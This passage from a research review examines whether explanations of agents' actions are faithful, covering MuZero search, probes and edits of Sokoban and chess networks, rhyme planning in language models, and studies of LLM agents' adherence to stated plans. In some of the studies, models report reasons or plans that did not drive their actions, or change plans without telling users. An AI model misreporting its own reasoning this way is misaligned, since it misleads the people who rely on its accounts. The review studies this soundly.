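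The favorable result for the new score is also weaker than it looks, because Clifford and colleagues picked a trajectory with a good result before making the comparison. For the robot that has to wait 17 steps at a shut door, going left takes 10.1 steps on average and going right takes 10. Its best recorded trip went left through an open door in 5 steps, so going right looks twice as long by comparison, although it is slightly better on average. Clifford and colleagues also change only one action at a time, so they can't rule out a better course that requires two changes, like the one that reached the goal in the grid world with the fire.

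To support the claim that the agent's choice was best, an explanation needs trips chosen without regard to their results and enough runs of each alternative to average out luck. It should also include any alternatives that did better, because a user who sees only the worse ones cannot tell whether the agent may have made a mistake.

### Courses the agent would never take

COViz uses the second-best action because Amitai and colleagues consider it the agent's most likely alternative. But an agent that always picks the best-ranked action never takes the second-best one, and may have had little training on what follows it. The robot's policy would never lead it to step right at the junction and then immediately turn around.

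Forcing a longer sequence of actions keeps the agent from turning back immediately but takes it further from familiar situations. Suppose the right-hand route includes an elevator that the robot has never learned to use. Forced to go right, it presses the wrong buttons and takes 40 steps. This robot would in fact do that, but a practiced robot would take only 10. A user could easily conclude that the route is bad when the problem is the robot's lack of experience. The 40 steps aren't the robot's reason for going left either, if it chose left by comparing 7.7 with 10.

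A learned model of the environment adds its own errors in states the agent rarely visited. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit for both of their world models and suggest more varied exploration during training. Tsirtsis and colleagues instead exclude any combination of severity and therapy theme that never occurred in their data, by giving it a reward of minus infinity. This prevents unsupported claims about untried treatments, but it also leaves users' questions about those treatments unanswered.

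## Do learned agents plan internally, and do those plans drive their actions?

The possible futures in a counterfactual explanation usually come from a simulator outside the agent. But some agents simulate possible futures themselves before every action, and others have no simulator but have neural networks that contain information about their future moves. Either kind of agent may have a plan that an explanation could report, but the explanation would be faithful only if that plan helped produce the action.

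### Choosing an action by searching ahead

Under receding-horizon control, an agent uses a model of its environment to find the sequence of, say, five actions with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first action, discards the other four and searches again from the new state. Each search reaches one step further into the future than the last, which can change the plan. Suppose the delivery robot looks five steps ahead and sets off to collect a parcel worth 2. One step later, a parcel worth 10 down a side corridor comes within range, so the robot heads there instead. It abandons its first plan after one step, even though both parcels were on its map from the start and nothing unexpected happened.

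An agent with four possible actions has 1,024 sequences of five actions to compare, and about a trillion sequences of 20. Tree search examines only the more promising ones. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a program that searches with a model it learned from its own play. The model takes an internal summary of the situation and an action, and predicts the next summary and the reward. MuZero also learns to estimate how good a situation is and to give each action a probability before any search. These probabilities are called the policy prior.

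To choose an action, MuZero runs many simulations from the present situation. At each simulated step it takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of the simulations so far, P is the policy prior, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried action a in situation s, N(s) is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25. The second term favors actions that have a high prior and few tries. Suppose the search has tried action A 13 times and action B 3 times. A has a Q of 0.5 and a prior of 0.7, and B has a Q of 0.6 and a prior of 0.1. A then scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and B scores 0.6 + 0.125 = 0.725, so the next simulation tries A again, although B has the higher average result.

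When a simulation reaches a new situation, MuZero estimates that situation's value and updates the averages along the path. After perhaps 100 simulations, it takes the action it tried most often. During training, it instead draws an action at random, favoring those it tried more often. It then searches again from the state it has reached.

The search's preferred line, found by following the most-tried action from each situation to the next, is the obvious candidate for the agent's plan. It is a real part of the computation, but few simulations reach its later steps. If 60% of simulations follow the preferred action at each step, only about 8 of the 100 are still on the line after five steps. The line also leaves out the other branches, whose results affected the choice too. Because MuZero's model predicts a single next situation for each action, its search tree couldn't contain separate branches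 for an open and a shut door.

MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and its own choices, but not what the next situation will look like. An observer can therefore read the actions in a planned line, but may not recognize anything in the model's internal summaries between them.

### How far to trust the agent's own model

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on cart-pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. It compared the total reward the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the sequence would actually have brought. For the agent's own behavior, the prediction errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with each further step.

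They then ranked every possible sequence of four actions (eight in cart-pole) by how likely the agent was to take it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences, as expected, since it learned from the agent's own games. So if a user asks why MuZero rejected a course of action, the search can supply the estimate that counted against it, but the model is least reliable for actions the agent is unlikely to take.

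The policy prior partly protects MuZero from these errors by keeping the search in familiar situations. He et al. removed this protection by giving every action the same prior, and replaced the value estimates at the end of each simulation with random continuations to isolate the effect of the model. The search then did much worse in cart-pole with the learned model than with the true rules, and with the learned model it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the prior, searching beat using the prior alone in cart-pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout.

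In its ordinary form, with value estimates, MuZero did substantially better with search than without it in all three games, so the search must change some of its actions. But when the prior alone favors the action MuZero takes, the agent would probably have taken it without searching. The predicted future then explains, at most, why the search didn't change the choice.

### Forecasting from plans and from simulations

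A plan that the agent reconsiders at every step can still be a good forecast of its actions. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) measured how well such plans predict actions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Chung and colleagues compared four agents. MuZero and Thinker both plan with a learned model, but Thinker also learns how to use the model instead of following a fixed search procedure. DRC has no such model, but it solves more puzzles when given extra time to compute, so researchers suspected that it plans internally. IMPALA, an ordinary actor-critic agent, shows no sign of planning. After training each agent on 25 million steps, they trained a separate network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 steps of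 the agent's play to forecast its next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

The predictor succeeded for MuZero 40% of the time when it received only the current board and action, and 87% of the time when it also received the search's preferred line. If mistakes were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much, while the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. The remaining failures for MuZero could be due to changes of plan or to mistakes by the predictor, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

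For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also tried forward simulation. They trained a model of the game alongside each agent, ran the agent in that model for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. The resulting forecasts were even better than those based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker. IMPALA has no known plan, yet simulation predicts its next five actions very well, so an accurate forecast of an agent's actions is no evidence that the agent planned them.

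The simulations worked well because the learned model was almost perfect. Chung and colleagues made the model worse in three ways: they made it much smaller, cancelled a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displayed the player up to one step away from its true position. Predicting actions from plans then generally lost less accuracy than predicting them from simulations. An agent running in a bad model soon meets boards unlike any it has trained on and behaves oddly, whereas a search can still find a sensible plan if the rewards and values are roughly right.

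A second task was to predict whether the agent would stand on a particular blue square within five steps. The square had no effect on the reward. Plans and accurate simulations helped, but the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't, perhaps because the agents ignored the square. With the spoiled models, neither approach was consistently better.

The plans and simulations in this comparison came from different agents, so some of the difference in robustness may be due to the agents rather than the forecasting method. Chung and colleagues didn't simulate MuZero because that would have meant running a full search at every simulated step. They also trained only one agent of each type for the tests with spoiled models.

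### Plans in an agent without a model

Chung and colleagues couldn't tell whether DRC's internal activity helped the predictor because it contained a plan or just because it represented the board in a form that was easier to learn from. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

DRC's network runs its three layers three times before each action. Each layer keeps the layout of the board and stores 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from a square's numbers the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board, and they were too simple to solve the puzzle themselves.

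The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows over the whole board, usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Bush and colleagues found that these routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and that the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows came to match its later behavior more closely. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could decode its routes well.

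None of this shows that the agent acts on the routes. To test that, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the network's activity. They added the pattern for "never" to squares along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent went on to solve the level the long way. In half of the levels the two routes were for the agent itself, and in the other half they were for a box. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, the researchers made edits of the same size in random directions:

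| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sent the agent the long way in nearly a third of cases, with large differences between random directions, so an edit that changes behavior may simply have disrupted the network. The edits based on the probes worked much better, and the routes decoded with the probes afterwards changed to match. However, Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step, so the experiment shows that the agent follows its represented route while repeated edits hold that route in place. It doesn't show that a single change to the plan would last.

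### Which plan, and how firmly held?

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another DRC agent on harder levels. Their probe for the boxes' directions was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. Editing the network to send a box in a chosen direction worked 49.3% of the time on average. In many of the failures, the chosen direction would have got the box stuck, and the agent did not push it that way. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

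For the agent's own movements, the same two figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probe predicted those movements fairly well. This seems to contradict the success rates of over 90% that Bush and colleagues found. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the results differ because the agent's planned path affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. In the levels Bush and colleagues used, the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes. So the correct explanation of the agent's movements can change from one step to the next, from its own planned path while it is walking to the box's path while it is pushing.

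The agent also revises its plans. In one level, the probe first showed a box going down and then right, but the agent later changed the route. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the agent and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one and followed it. Sometimes the agent walked in circles before making a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster while circling than at other times. It was using the time to compute, since circling gave it no new information about the board. Giving the agent six extra steps of computation at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%.

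It is less clear whether DRC compares several plans before choosing one. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent improves a single plan rather than choosing between complete alternatives. Their later work found something closer to a comparison. The network stores routes in parts of its internal state called path channels. If two routes for a box look equally good, both appear at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two routes, both stayed active.

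Shorter routes tend to win this contest because the network extends every route a few squares at a time, so a short one connects the box to the target sooner. The network doesn't compare the routes' lengths or rewards. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, but a longer route doesn't have a weaker signal. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. If the agent said "I took this route because it has a smaller penalty", it would usually be right about the penalty, and the explanation would usually predict its choice, but it would misdescribe how the network chose.

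The path channels also made the interventions more precise. Editing the channels for box movements changed the agent's next action in 86.3% of cases, and editing those for the agent's own movements changed it in 53.2%. Wiping what these 59 channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Part of this difference is due to there being more path channels, but wiping only 37 of them still cut the success rate by 41.3%.

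### Looking ahead in chess, and ignoring the result

Sokoban is a small environment, and researchers built DRC partly to study planning. Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, is one of the strongest chess programs. It normally runs a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search and studied the network that proposes moves from the board position in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. Each puzzle has a best first move, a reply by the opponent, and a best third move.

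If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the first move should depend on what it represents about the third. Jenner and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from a run on a slightly different input. They altered the board, for example by adding or removing a piece, and copied the resulting activity into the original run, one square at a time. Copying it for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in either move or in the alteration, the strongest effect averaged 0.55.

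They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. They cut it by setting one number out of about 1.5 million to zero, and this had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was likely to help, and they followed only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. Cruz also found that how the network looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

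Leela sometimes represents the winning line but plays a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move Leela would have chosen if its network had stopped after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output didn't. In these puzzles too, Leela represented the winning line, and that representation still raised the probability of the winning first move. In one example, cutting the connection between the two squares lowered that probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, but even at 5.8%, Leela ranked another move higher.

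In 87.3% of these puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice. The network's last layers shift toward safer play. To test whether this shift made Leela miss the winning move, Sandmann and colleagues edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With that edit, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles. It would therefore be wrong to explain Leela's original move by the line it had worked out, even though that line influenced the network. Explaining the move by Leela's value estimates would also fail, because in 97.0% of the puzzles the estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move Leela chose.

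### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is in effect an action. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends with "a starving rabbit".

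Lindsey and colleagues found that when a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, it did not wait until the end of the second line to look for a rhyme. Features (components of the network's activity that each stand for one concept) for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word and inserted another, the model ended the line with the new word and changed the words leading up to it. The same edit at other positions had no effect.

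Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, think a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes it to produce that word later and also changes what it writes before then. Their simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent the noun. Among the Qwen-3 models they studied, the smallest always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

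Removing the features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an" but hardly affected their choice of "a", which they write by default. So "because I was going to say *accountant*" can explain why a model wrote "an", but the same kind of explanation would be wrong for the "a" in "a biologist", even if the model had planned the noun.

The same models planned very little when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme sound represented at the end of the first line, and the larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time. Without this change, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. The models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme when they continued from the second line they had originally written, so they weren't choosing the earlier words to lead up to it. Near the end of the second line, they used the first line to pick a word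 that fit.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break of a couplet could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models because they took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. A developer who relied on the probe would have concluded that all three of the largest models had a plan at the line break, but only Gemma used the information there. The Gemma result comes from only five pairs of prompts, with success rates between 40% and 90% per pair.

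*What's the plan?* (2026) describes circuits in other language models that are similar to those in Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen found more planning in larger models, so results for models of this size may understate how much the strongest current models plan.

### When does a plan explain the action?

A probe can detect a plan that the agent doesn't use, so a faithful explanation needs evidence from intervention. But not every successful intervention is evidence of a plan. In the Sokoban network, the edits that changed the agent's next action most reliably, in 99.7% of cases, were to channels that represent only that action. Overwriting these channels changes what the agent does but doesn't show why it was going to do something else.

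A better test is to change a later step in the plan and see whether the present action changes. The chess experiment changed the third move and checked the first, and the language experiments changed "accountant" and checked "an". For the robot, the test would be to edit its representation of going through the door without touching the signal for the next turn. If the robot then goes right, and random edits of the same size don't do this, its plan to use the door helped produce the left turn. If it still goes left, "I will go through the door" may be only a forecast, even though someone read it from inside the robot.

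A plan may have influenced an action even if trying to edit the plan doesn't change the action. The robot might go left both because of its plan and out of habit, so removing either one would change nothing. An edit can also be too weak to alter the plan, or so strong that the network behaves erratically, as Taufeeque and colleagues found when they strengthened theirs. And a successful edit in one situation doesn't show that the plan drives the action in another. Leela's look-ahead determines its move in some puzzles, but its preference for safety overrides the look-ahead in others, so the test has to cover the action being explained.

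The test is easier with an agent that searches, because its plan is explicit. For example, one can block the preferred line at its third step, rerun the search, and see whether the agent still takes the same first action. If it does, the action didn't depend on that line, and a more accurate explanation may be that several continuations looked good or that the policy prior favored the action from the start.

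It is harder to find evidence for the kind of plan that makes the robot's left turn sensible, which includes what to do if the door is shut. Sokoban involves no chance, and Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each chess puzzle, so neither experiment shows whether a learned agent represents such a plan in advance. A simulation can show that the robot will turn back, but not that the robot represents turning back or that this representation affects its choice at the junction. To show that, someone would have to change the representation and see the robot choose differently.

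## Do language-model agents carry out the plans they state?

A language-model agent can write its plan in ordinary sentences, which can be read without a probe. But the written plan may have no effect on the agent's actions, just as a plan detected by a probe may have none. Language models playing poker almost always make the move they have just announced. Agents doing household, web and programming tasks often don't carry out longer plans as written, and driving models often choose a path that doesn't fit the decision they have just stated. Even when an agent's actions match its plan, it may have chosen them for other reasons.

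### How a plan enters the agent's loop

Most of these agents work in a loop known as ReAct. A simple program sends the language model the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes a short thought and an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. To get a plan, the program prompts the model for one near the start and adds the answer to the record.

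Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot and has written "go left, go through the door, go on to the destination". Two steps later, the record contains the task, the plan, two moves and a report that the door is shut. The model chooses its next move based on all this text. The plan will often influence the move, because the model has learned to write text that fits what came before. But the loop has no step that compares the move with the plan, and no filter like the one Bratman and colleagues proposed, which discards options that conflict with the plan.

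An agent's action can match its stated plan without being influenced by it. For example, a model that plans to go through an open door would probably have gone through it without a plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a large study of programming agents, found that they followed a standard plan to varying degrees when their instructions included one. When the instructions didn't, the agents followed their own strategy, which partly overlapped with the standard plan. Where the two overlap, an agent that ignores the plan can still appear to follow it.

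### Longer plans rarely survive intact

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on four benchmarks. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, Mind2Web and WebArena involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified involves fixing problems in real software. Each model wrote a plan and then acted in an ordinary ReAct loop.

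A rule-based checker then looked for the planned steps among the agent's actions. If the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine, the agent had to do these things in that order. It could do other things in between, such as trying a second countertop, but a single missing step meant that it had not kept to the plan. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

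| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

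(The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified.)

The decline is partly due to longer plans having more steps that can go wrong. An agent that carries out each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, would complete 51% of three-step plans, 26% of six-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans. DeepSeek's results on Mind2Web fall at roughly this rate. The decline is steeper on ALFWorld, where Gemma kept to 91.7% of its shortest plans but only 4.8% of those with six or seven steps. The agents also had at most 24 actions per task, so some may have run out before finishing a long plan.

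The checker can't tell a lapse from a good decision. If the robot turns back because the door is shut, its plan counts as broken even though turning back was sensible. Contingent plans are especially hard to score. One ALFWorld plan for heating a tomato and throwing it away said the tomato might be in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent looked in the fridge and then took the tomato from the countertop. That is the right way to use such a plan, but no run could carry out both branches in full. Oota and colleagues warn that scores for contingent plans aren't comparable with scores for other plans.

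Their rating of plan adherence treats revisions differently. A language model judges how much of the plan the agent completed, and is instructed to use the new plan if the agent explicitly revised the old one. The robot would score well if it wrote "the door is shut, so I will take the right-hand route" and then did so. But the adherence results cover agents whose programs enforced the plan, so they don't show how many of the broken plans in the table were sensible revisions.

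People also find it hard to decide whether an agent has kept to its plan. Two annotators judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one annotator and 0.34 with the other. The checker therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

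### Making the agent follow its plan

Oota and colleagues also wrote programs that impose a plan on the agent. The model first declares one of four types of plan. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and a sequential plan allows revision after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. A search plan consists of several candidate plans, and the program tries each one from a fresh start and keeps the most promising attempt. The success rates on ALFWorld were:

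| Model | No plan | Plan not enforced | Declared type enforced | Best single type for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% |
| Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 56.0% | 60.0% |

Writing a plan made little difference unless a program enforced it, and on Mind2Web all three models did slightly worse with an unenforced plan than with none. Enforcing the declared type of plan beat not enforcing it in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. DeepSeek's 91.8% comes from using search for every task, whatever type of plan the model declared. The several attempts that search makes explain only part of its benefit, because DeepSeek succeeded 52.6% of the time when it made three attempts without a plan and the same judge picked one.

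If a program gives the agent the steps of its plan one at a time, "this was the next step in my plan" is, by design, a faithful explanation of why the agent worked on that step. It doesn't explain why the agent carried out the step in a particular way.

Oota and colleagues compared each model's choices of plan type with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks, and found no reliable difference in success. An agent that says it chose a step-by-step plan because the task called for one may be reporting its reason correctly, but it is probably wrong about what the task called for.

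### Failed attempts and revised plans

An agent may also try to follow its plan and fail. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents plans based on experts' annotations for 104 tasks on live websites. The plans averaged only three subgoals, but the main model, GPT-5-nano, completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the tasks. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it tried to open a link directly, it failed 32% of the time. A plan can explain why an agent clicked on something even if the click achieved nothing.

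Aghzal and colleagues also had agents write their own plans and revise them once if a subgoal kept failing. The agent could continue from the last subgoal it had completed or start again with a new plan. After the revision, agents completed more subgoals and more tasks, although their plans had become less like the experts'. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched an expert's fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. For plans in PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each step requires and changes, the share stayed at 84.6%, but the revised plans left out 14.5% of the experts' steps, up from 2.2%.

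By the time it revised its plan, the agent had seen the website and could plan for the pages that were there. Someone who only compared the plans with the experts' would have mistaken an improvement for a decline. (A language model judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal, and Aghzal and colleagues checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.)

A user can follow changes to an agent's plan only if the agent reports them. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that many agents that operate a computer through its screen change their plans without telling the user. Their system displays the plan, and revisions change only the remaining steps, so the record of completed steps stays intact. On their own, the agents fell short on 26 of 38 difficult tasks. When a person could see and correct the plan, results improved on 23 of those 26 tasks, including 17 that succeeded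 completely, with about two corrections per task. This improvement combines the effects of a visible plan, a knowledgeable helper and a second attempt.

### Announcing a single poker move

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied a much shorter commitment. Three models each played 200 hands of Texas Hold'em poker. In one version of the agent, the model reasoned in writing, stated its decision on a labelled line and then gave its action in a form the game could read. The action contradicted the labelled decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

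Wang then ignored the label and used a program to infer the decision from the free text. The apparent rate of contradiction rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program took the last phrase that looked like a decision, so it could misread text that mentioned several options. If a model wrote "I should raise, although some players would say it is best to call", the program would record a call.

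The decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning. Wang had Haiku state its chance of winning the hand, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which calling breaks even), a rule and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule, Haiku should have raised, because 0.42 is more than 0.05 above 0.167, but it decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

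Haiku misapplied its own rule this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and in all but one it chose a more cautious move than the rule required. In a further test, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. DeepSeek made such errors in only 3.1% of its decisions. Its other mistakes came mostly from poor estimates of its chances and from close decisions.

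In these hands, "I followed the rule" would be an unfaithful explanation even though Haiku did what it had announced. The remark about marginal strength may be closer to the real reason, since the errors became rarer when the instructions ruled out such considerations.

### Why the results differ

Plan length alone can't explain the difference between poker and household tasks. If an agent contradicted each step of a plan as rarely as Haiku contradicted its labelled decision in poker, it would still keep to 93% of its ten-step plans. But on ALFWorld's household tasks, the models kept to almost none of their eight- to ten-step plans.

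The choice of measure probably explains some of these results. Wang's two methods gave 0.7% and 26.4% for the same model. Oota and colleagues' checker has to interpret free text, and its mistakes add up over a long plan. If it missed 5% of the steps an agent had carried out, it would reject 40% of the ten-step plans that the agent had carried out in full.

The tasks also differ in how much new information the agent receives between stating its intention and acting. A poker model receives none, because it writes its decision and its action one line apart in the same reply. A household agent writes its plan before it has seen where everything is, and each action can reveal that an assumption was wrong. It may also be unable to do what it intended, whereas a poker model only has to name a legal move.

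Nobody has yet varied plan length, measure and task separately, and the two studies used different models. If household agents labelled each action with its plan step and reported every revision to the plan, researchers could count forgotten steps, failed attempts and changes of plan separately.

### How long does a plan affect the model?

A plan might stop influencing an agent while its text is still in the record. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B. In each of 80 ALFWorld tasks, they asked the model for a plan before its second action and then let it continue. They replayed the same actions and observations without the request or the plan, and compared the network's activity just before each action:

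contrast = 1 − cos(activity with the plan, activity without it)

The contrast is 0 when the two activity patterns point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers, it fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

These figures don't show that the model forgot the plan after one action. The replay without the plan still contains the thoughts and actions that the model wrote while it could see the plan. If the robot thought "I am heading for the door", that sentence would restore part of the plan. The records with and without the plan also differ in length and structure. Mehta and Datta didn't test whether filler text of the same length, or a plan with its words shuffled, would have had the same effect. In an exploratory test of another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time to about 0.13.

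The experiment also doesn't show whether the plan changed any actions. Mehta and Datta had the model respond to each record without the plan but discarded those responses. Comparing them with the original actions would have tested this more directly, but it would have required several responses per step because the model's output is partly random.

In a separate test, Mehta and Datta deleted old messages from the agent's record, as many agents have to do on long tasks. With the full record, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. With only its basic instructions and the four latest messages, it succeeded in 22.0%, and when it also kept the plan, it succeeded in 20.7%. The plan evidently couldn't replace the lost observations and actions. But this result doesn't show that the plan had no influence, because it could have shaped the early actions and still been of little use by itself later.

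### Written reasoning and a car's movements

Some driving models look at camera images, write a few sentences of reasoning and then output a path for the car. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose the path. On 200 scenes, they compared versions of a model called Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted a better path even when its reasoning had not improved or had got worse.

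They then trained their own model to write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, such as "keep lane", before outputting the path. Another language model judged whether these parts were consistent with each other in about 20,000 scenes. Before reinforcement learning, the decision was consistent with the justification 95.1% of the time, but the path was consistent with the decision only 60.1% of the time and with the justification only 43.2%.

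The driving model was least reliable at turning its stated decision into movement, the step where the poker models were most reliable. The type of action may explain this difference. A poker model only has to repeat a word such as "call", while a driving model has to turn "keep lane" into a series of positions on the road.

Foutter and colleagues also trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to spot inconsistencies, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. After this training, the model's path was consistent with its decision 82.5% of the time and with its justification 71.1% of the time. The average error in the path was about 4% larger than with training for accuracy alone.

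Foutter and colleagues stress that faithful reasoning must be consistent with the path a model chooses, but that consistency doesn't prove the reasoning is faithful. A model could choose its path directly from the camera images and write a justification to match. One test is to change "keep lane" to "turn right" in the written reasoning and see whether the path turns. Foutter and colleagues describe this kind of test but consider it generally impractical as a training objective.

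To test unusual situations, the researchers edited hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes and checked whether each model responded appropriately in both its reasoning and its path. The model trained with Pinocchio did so in about five scenes (7.6%), and a newer version of Alpamayo in about three (4.6%). Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the reasoning determines the path, because the sight of the cyclist could change each of them separately.

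### What self-explanations add

Models' explanations of their own answers can still be informative. Mayne and colleagues found that these explanations helped observers predict a model's answers to slightly altered questions. They also tried replacing each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. In all five families, self-explanations produced more of the possible improvement in prediction than the replacements did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the figures were 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with replacements.

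This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider can't get from the answer alone. Even the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, showed this advantage. But explanations by outsiders, who could only guess at the model's reasons, gave most of the same benefit. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's behavior without reporting what went on inside it.

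The benefit also varied by subject, from 42.8% of the possible improvement on diabetes questions to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. One could test a stated plan the same way, by asking observers what the robot will do if the door is shut, both with and without showing them the plan. A plan that mentions only going through the door might mislead them.

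## Do explanations stay faithful when behavior shapes later data?

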